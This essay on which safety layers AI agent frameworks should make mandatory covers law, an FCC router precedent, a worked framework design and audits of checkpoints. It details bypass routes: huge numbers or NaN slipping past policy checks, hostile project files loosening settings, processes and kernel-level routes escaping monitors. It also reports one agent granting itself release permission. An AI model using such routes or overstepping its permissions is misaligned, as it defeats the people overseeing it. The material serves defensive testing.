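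California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers who train the largest AI models, so it doesn't cover a company that only writes a framework. AB 316, another California law that took effect at the same time, is broader. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This could matter to a framework maker sued over a deletion, although the claimant would still have to show that the maker was liable.

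China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that offer generative AI services to the public in China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. A company that offers a hosted agent could have duties under them, while one that only publishes framework code for developers would probably have none.

Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would apply to framework makers only if countries wrote it into their own laws or purchasing rules. A principle that humans must stay in control also leaves open which humans, and administrators, developers and users may want different things from the same switch.

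### A proposal to regulate what users see

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose requiring certain features in agents' user interfaces. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six kinds of feature that a law could require, including controls for interrupting an agent or taking over from it, a visible record of its plans and actions, and a display showing whether it is running in a sandbox and whether the sandbox still works.

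Many makers already offer some of these features because users like them. Feng and colleagues still want the law to require them, to stop developers from removing them "out of convenience, market pressures, or A/B testing". Their proposal addresses removal more directly than the three American bills do.

Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that makers have little commercial reason to offer. Their main example is sandbox status, which few products show. Displaying it could have revealed that CrewAI's code tool had fallen back to a weaker sandbox. They acknowledge that a poor measure of sandbox health would mislead people, and nobody yet knows which measures are best.

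A rule about user interfaces can also lead to changes in the framework, because a stop button is useless unless the framework can stop the agent. Inspectors can check compliance with such a rule fairly easily. But a framework often has no user interface, and a stop button doesn't help when an agent runs overnight with nobody watching. The duty would usually fall on the developer of the finished application, who might have to replace the framework to comply.

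The choice of compulsory features also matters. A stop button requires nothing of users until they need it, but users could start clicking through an approval screen without reading it. Feng and colleagues recommend testing interface rules on users because such rules can backfire. Their paper analyses existing designs and doesn't test the effect of any rule.

### The router rule that locked out open firmware

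American regulators have already dealt with software that users can change in ways that harm other people. A Wi-Fi router that transmits too strongly or on the wrong channel can disrupt other equipment, including weather radar near airports, while the person who changed the setting may notice only a better signal.

In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tightened its rules for 5 GHz routers, requiring makers to secure the software so that users couldn't push the radio beyond its approved limits. The following March, the FCC published security requirements for makers seeking approval. It asked how they prevented people from installing outside firmware, the software that runs a device, and named DD-WRT, a popular open-source version. After protests, the FCC rewrote the question in November 2015 and explained that it wanted to protect the radio settings, not ban open firmware.

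Router makers could comply with the rule without blocking all outside software. TP-Link blocked all of it, including programs that could have improved the router's security, according to CommLawBlog (2016). This was probably the cheapest way for TP-Link to comply. Other makers did not go that far. Asus promised to keep supporting people who modify their routers, according to Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016).

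The FCC then pursued TP-Link over a different fault. Some of its routers let users in the United States change the country setting and transmit above the approved power on restricted channels. The fault affected the 2.4 GHz band, which the new rule didn't cover. In an August 2016 settlement, TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and set up a compliance programme. It also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*.

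The settlement required TP-Link only to investigate ways to permit outside firmware on 5 GHz routers while still meeting the security rules, according to Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*, a copy of an Ars Technica report. EFF, a digital rights group, overstated this requirement when it welcomed the settlement as a win and wrote that TP-Link would have to allow outside firmware. The settlement also bound only one company. Lawmakers should not plan on this method, because the regulator had to use an unrelated violation to repair a side effect of its own rule.

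In effect, the FCC objected to an easy switch in the official software but tried to keep a harder route open for people who wanted to replace it. A law on agents could similarly forbid commercial frameworks from offering a one-word opt-out for a layer that protects outsiders, while expressly preserving everyone's right to change the source code. If the law didn't preserve that right, a cautious company might close its code or block all plugins, making it harder for outside researchers to find and fix its mistakes.

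Radio rules, however, are easier to write and enforce than rules for agent frameworks. The FCC can set a numerical power limit, approve a router before anyone sells it, and rely on chips that enforce the limit regardless of the firmware. Agent frameworks have no comparable limit to measure, and nobody approves them before release.

### Who should have the legal duty

The main argument for binding framework makers by law is that one maker can add a checkpoint once for thousands of developers. The phone kits that switched off certificate checks had similar reach, and most users of the affected apps had probably never heard of the kits, so they couldn't have chosen a safer one. Checking that a few framework makers comply would also be cheaper than checking every developer who uses their frameworks.

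Some makers are volunteers, though. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, that 66% of practitioners were unaware of the Act's compliance deadline and unready for it. Many of them may have no duties under the Act. But a volunteer who can't afford a lawyer may stop publishing anyway, and users would then lose security fixes.

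Developers who dislike a legal requirement can move to an unregulated fork of the framework. This weakens the case for regulation less than it seems to, because most people use the official version and a law can still reach anyone who sells a fork. A popular free framework that earns its makers no money is a harder problem. Exempting it leaves people who run it at home without legal protection, but regulating it may end the project.

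Legal duties are best divided by what each party can control. Commercial framework makers could have a duty to send every tool call through a checkpoint, refuse calls when the check can't run, keep the agent away from its own settings and provide a working stop control. They can do this without knowing the agent's task. The company that sells or deploys the finished agent should answer for the rules, credentials and approvals, which depend on the task. Volunteers who earn nothing from their code should stay exempt, and companies that build on that code should have to test it.

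Lawmakers should also avoid naming particular technologies. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of its duties won't apply until December 2027. The Act's requirement to protect a product's configuration from unauthorised changes still suits agents well because it doesn't specify a method. A law drafted today that required a Docker container or a yes-or-no prompt could be out of date before it took effect.

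## A worked decision for one framework, and how to test it

Suppose a small company publishes an open-source framework called Errand, with shell, email and payment tools. A shop uses it to build an agent that tidies the shop's website files, answers customers and issues refunds. Errand's maintainers have to decide which safety layers the shop's developer may switch off, without knowing anything about the shop. The table gives one reasonable set of choices.

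| Layer | When first installed | Default, opt-out or fixed | Who may change it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Every call to all three tools passes through it | Fixed | Nobody, short of editing the source | Every other rule depends on it, and hardly anyone has a reason to remove it |
| Deny rules | Refuse to wipe a disk or delete the home folder | Short list fixed, the rest adjustable | Developers and administrators can add rules and remove their own | Nobody needs an agent for these few actions, but other needs differ |
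| Human prompt | Asks about refunds, deletions and emails to new addresses | On by default, with an opt-out. Refusal when nobody answers is fixed | The developer, unless an administrator has locked it | Overnight agents have nobody to ask, and frequent prompts teach people to click yes |
| Sandbox | Shell commands can write only in the project and have no network | On by default. To opt out, the developer declares other isolation | The developer or an administrator, at start-up | Some machines can't run it, and some developers already use a virtual machine |
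| Log | Keeps a short local record of each decision | Fixed for the developer, with an opt-out for the user | Whoever runs the agent, at start-up | Investigators need it, but EU law may require the opt-out |
| Protected settings | The agent and project files can tighten limits but not loosen them | Fixed | Nobody, short of editing the source | A stranger's planted text can steer the agent |

The checkpoint adds very little delay to the shop's work. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) measured a permission layer called Oathpost on one laptop. The median decision took between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds, depending on where the check sat, including the time to write the log entry. A model usually takes longer than that to write the command.

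The payment tool needs a rule that the shell doesn't, because a $40 refund and a $40,000 refund are the same tool call with a different number. Errand's payment tool won't start until the developer sets a maximum amount and lists the accounts that may receive money. The maintainers can't choose the maximum because they don't know what the shop sells. A hurried developer could enter a billion dollars, but an auditor could find that figure. Since the sandbox can't limit refunds, the shop should also ask the payment service for a key with its own refund limit.

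If the framework made the approval prompt for refunds permanent, as some maintainers would, staff at a shop that issues 200 small refunds a day would soon approve them all without reading them. The shop's developer could do better with a rule that allows refunds under $50 to the original card and sends the rest to a person.

### A rough cost test

The sandbox is the closest of these decisions. If Errand offered no opt-out at all, careless developers would keep their protection, but developers with a good reason to remove the sandbox would suffer and some people would fork the framework. A simple formula can compare these effects. Per deployment and per year, fixing a layer pays if:

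r(1 − f)pH > qc + rfx

All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of deployments that would drop the layer with nothing in its place | 0.2 |
| f | Share of those that would fork the framework if the layer were fixed | 0.25 |
| p | Yearly chance of a harm that the layer would have prevented | 0.01 |
| H | Cost of that harm | $50,000 |
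| q | Share of deployments with a good reason to remove the layer | 0.1 |
| c | Yearly cost to each of them of keeping it | $500 |
| x | Added yearly harm from each fork, for instance through missed security fixes | $200 |

The formula is easier to follow with 1,000 deployments. If developers can remove the sandbox, 200 deployments run without it, and each loses an average of $500 a year (a 1% chance of losing $50,000). If the maintainers make the sandbox mandatory, 50 of those 200 fork the framework and 150 keep the protection, which saves $75,000. But 100 deployments with a good reason to remove the sandbox lose $500 each, and the 50 forks add $200 of harm each, for a total cost of $60,000. The benefit is $75 per deployment and the cost is $60, so making the sandbox mandatory is worthwhile.

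If half of the 200 fork instead of a quarter, the benefit falls to $50 and the cost rises to $70, so the answer reverses. The benefit and cost are equal when about 36% fork. Even if only a quarter fork, the answer also reverses if the yearly chance of harm is 0.7% instead of 1%.

The maintainers can change some of these values through better design. For example, letting developers declare that they already use a virtual machine might lower c to $100 (also an invented figure). Even if half of the 200 then fork, the $50 benefit exceeds the $30 cost. This is why isolation is compulsory for unattended commands in the table, but the developer can choose what kind.

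In practice, maintainers would know very few of these values:

- **r and q** are hard to separate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts off, but Docker's sandbox for coding agents starts Claude Code that way by default. Those users have isolation in place of the prompts, so they belong in q.
- **c** is the easiest to find out, because maintainers can ask developers how much time a layer costs them.
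- **f and x** are largely unknown. A company can change its private copy of a framework without telling anyone.
- **p** is probably the least certain, because public incidents don't show how often agents cause harm.
- **H** varies enormously, though a limit on the payment key puts a ceiling on part of it.

Counting harm that the layer would have missed also overstates p. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If Errand's prompt did no better, a hypothetical benefit of $75, calculated as if the prompt caught everything, would fall to about $10.

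The formula also gives a dollar lost by the shop's customer the same weight as a dollar of the developer's time, although the customer never chose the framework. Maintainers can reasonably give customers' losses more weight. I don't think anyone should quote the result as evidence.

 The test is useful mainly for finding out which guess a decision depends on.

### Forbidden calls, odd numbers and unanswered prompts

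Errand's maintainers can test most of its layers without a language model by sending tool calls straight to the checkpoint, as Fokou did with OpenParallax's 280 attacks. They replace the payment service with a stub that records each request but moves no money, then try to send a refund to an account that isn't on the list. Errand passes if the stub receives nothing and the log shows the refusal. The maintainers also need to send some permitted refunds, because a checkpoint that refused everything would otherwise pass.

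Shaw, who built Oathpost, tested it in a similar way. Oathpost can apply one policy in four places: inside the agent's program, in front of a tool server, on the network route, and in a coding agent's hook. Shaw sent the same cases through all four. The decisions matched in all 1,865 comparisons per run, but in five further cases the hook made no decision.

Each of those five cases contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more. The hook couldn't convert the number, so it wrongly treated the call as too large and never checked it against the policy. If the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. By default, sessions failed open, and the hook left the call to the coding agent's own permission system. An agent could then avoid Oathpost's policy by adding one huge number to a call. Shaw's handwritten cases missed this bug, and only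 a set of 1,360 generated cases with unusual values exposed it. Errand's maintainers should likewise try refunds of zero, minus one and 10³⁰ dollars, and a refund with a word where the amount should be.

They should also deliberately break the checkpoint to see whether their tests catch it. Shaw made 149 small changes to the code that passes calls to the policy, and the tests missed 73. Some of these changes had no effect on behaviour, but others exposed real gaps in the tests. In another experiment, Shaw made the code drop a call's arguments. Comparing decisions caught this in only 120 of 217 cases. The tests caught the other 97 by also comparing the request that reached the policy with the original call. Shaw studied one system with invented requests, so these results don't show how common such faults are elsewhere.

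*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a project with a sensible rule that the enforcement code had to pass its own tests before any benchmark with a live agent could begin. Otherwise, a broken checkpoint can go unnoticed because the model behaves well.

To test the human prompt, the maintainers need two actions in the same step. Suppose the agent proposes a refund that needs approval and an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The email should not go out until the shop has approved the refund. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, ran scripted tests of this kind on six frameworks. Five of them, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK, can ask for approval before an action runs. In all five, a parallel action ran while the first was still waiting for approval.

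Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether this is a bug, since the frameworks' documentation only implies that everything stops. But a person who clicks "reject" will probably assume that everything stopped. Errand should hold every action in a step that changes something until the person has answered. Its maintainers should also check that one approval produces only one refund, because Khan found that LangGraph can repeat an action that came just before the pause. They should also test pressing Stop during a slow payment, because Khan found conditions in all six frameworks in which an action still took effect after the program had reported it cancelled.

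### A missing sandbox and a hostile project file

To test the sandbox, the maintainers remove Bubblewrap from a Linux machine, start Errand with nobody present and have it propose a harmless command, such as creating a file, through its own shell tool. Errand passes if it refuses to run the command. A command typed by a person may not test the sandbox. Anthropic warns, for example, that commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside it.

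The maintainers should then put the sandbox back and try to read a hidden password file with every tool that can open files. Claude Code's file reader, for example, runs outside the sandbox, so a developer who tested only the shell would wrongly conclude that the file was safe.

A protection may also start a few seconds after the agent does. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) therefore begins each test run with an action the policy must refuse, and continues only once the control has refused it and logged the refusal. Errand could do the same whenever it starts, which would protect users as well as testers.

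To test the protected settings, the maintainers write a hostile project. For each setting that limits the agent, they put the strict value in the user's file and the loose value in the project's file, then try the forbidden action. Claude Code would have failed this test before version 2.1.285, because a project's file could override a user's ban on retrying failed commands outside the sandbox.

The agent should also try to loosen its own limits through the shell, the file editor, a script and a sub-agent. Sub-agents are easy to forget because they can have their own permission settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores a sub-agent's request for `bypassPermissions` only from version 2.1.267 onward.

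### Tools that skip the checkpoint

Toyoda and colleagues used a sensor in the operating system's kernel to find actions that a checkpoint and its log miss. The sensor recorded what programs did, regardless of what the agent's own software reported.

They identified 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect. For instance, an agent can start a process that keeps running after the tool call ends, or add a job to the computer's scheduler. By their analysis, five of the 15 routes avoid every control that sits above the kernel. In one test, they combined an agent's own permission checks with a gateway, a program that checks calls to tool servers. These controls checked all seven tool-server calls, but eight other actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect without a check.

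Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, a kernel-level control, which checked seven of the 15 test actions and missed all seven tool-server calls. They therefore recommend combining controls at different levels rather than relying on the kernel alone. Their test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the findings about the other 11 rest on analysis.

Errand's maintainers can run each tool on a test machine that records file changes and network connections, then look for changes with no matching log entry. They should also list every route to each harm. For example, the agent can issue a refund through the payment tool, or from the shell with `curl` if a command can read the payment key and reach the payment service. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes a search for such equivalent routes that found 11 bypasses. The paper excludes the affected routes from its guarantee, which is an honest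 choice when a maintainer can't close a gap.

A new tool can reopen a gap that the maintainers have closed. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports an audit of a system with rules about where an agent could put marked records. Three tools, which created, copied and summarised records, did not check those rules. The researchers then wrote an automated test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with every tool that can place one, and passes only if every attempt is refused. They also found that the agent had used the system's own tools to grant itself permission to release a record. Errand needs a similar test for every tool that can move money, send messages or delete files.

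Errand's maintainers have to repeat all these tests at each release. In Claude Code, a developer could write a hook to check shell commands, but according to Anthropic, that hook did not cover commands from a tool called Monitor until version 2.1.314. A developer who had tested the hook only on ordinary shell commands would have missed the gap. The maintainers should publish the version number with each set of results and list any tests they skipped.

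### Two audits of framework defaults

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether frameworks check the values in a tool call, such as a payment's amount and recipient, before the call takes effect. The June audit covers the public source code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. It lists the exact versions so that others can repeat it.

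LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none of them checks the values the model passes to those tools against a policy by default. Stripe's toolkit also lets developers restrict what the API key can do, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add approval steps to LangChain and LlamaIndex themselves.

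To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code ran the call against a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checkpoint Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on the approved list.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could adapt to its refusals. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls, but with so few trials, its true refusal rate for legitimate calls could still be about a quarter. The prepared attacks had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which checked whether each amount was greater than a maximum. The special value NaN ("not a number") passed because it never counts as greater than anything.

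Mellafe Zuvic also reports a separate benchmark of how often models attempted unauthorised calls under attack. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 leading ones. If that pattern holds in real use, p in the cost test depends heavily on the developer's choice of model, which the framework's maintainer doesn't control.

The audit has limits. Mellafe Zuvic was testing a personal project, didn't examine the software on Stripe's own servers, and doesn't claim that any of the three products has a security flaw in the formal sense. The products' makers could fairly reply that they leave these checks to developers on purpose.

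*Delegation Without Trust*, written in August by two researchers at the security company VotalAI, is more concerned with what happens when one agent passes its permissions to another. The researchers examined four frameworks, counting the Model Context Protocol as one, and used a different method for each kind:

| Framework | Method | Attacks prevented by default | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
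| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None of 4 | None of 8 |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Read the code | None of 4 | None of 8 |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Read the code | None of 4 | None of 8 |
| MCP, authorisation rules of 28 July 2026 | Read the specification | 1 of 4, partly | 1 of 8, and 5 partly |

The four attacks are tricking an agent into misusing permissions it rightly holds, reusing a stolen key, gaining permissions beyond the task, and hijacking a sub-agent that has too much access. The eight requirements include short-lived keys, narrower permissions for each sub-agent and decisions made outside the model. MCP does better against stolen keys because each key works only with the server it was issued for.

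The MCP row may be unreliable because one table in the paper gives MCP partial credit for replacing keys and withdrawing permissions but none for audit records, while another gives the opposite ratings. The AutoGen row is of limited use to anyone choosing a framework now, since Khan notes that AutoGen is in maintenance mode and Microsoft Agent Framework has succeeded it.

VotalAI sells a product that competes with the missing protections. The researchers also built a small permission system, which blocked all four attacks and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered keys. They haven't released its code, so nobody else can check those results.

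The two audits used different methods but agree about LangGraph, which makes that finding more credible. Neither shows how many real agents run without checks, because many developers may have added their own.

Developers can attach a checkpoint to these frameworks from outside. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate policy server that connects to LangChain, AutoGen or the OpenAI Agents SDK with about ten lines of code. The paper includes no test results, so developers who install the server should first test it with a refund to an account that isn't on the list.
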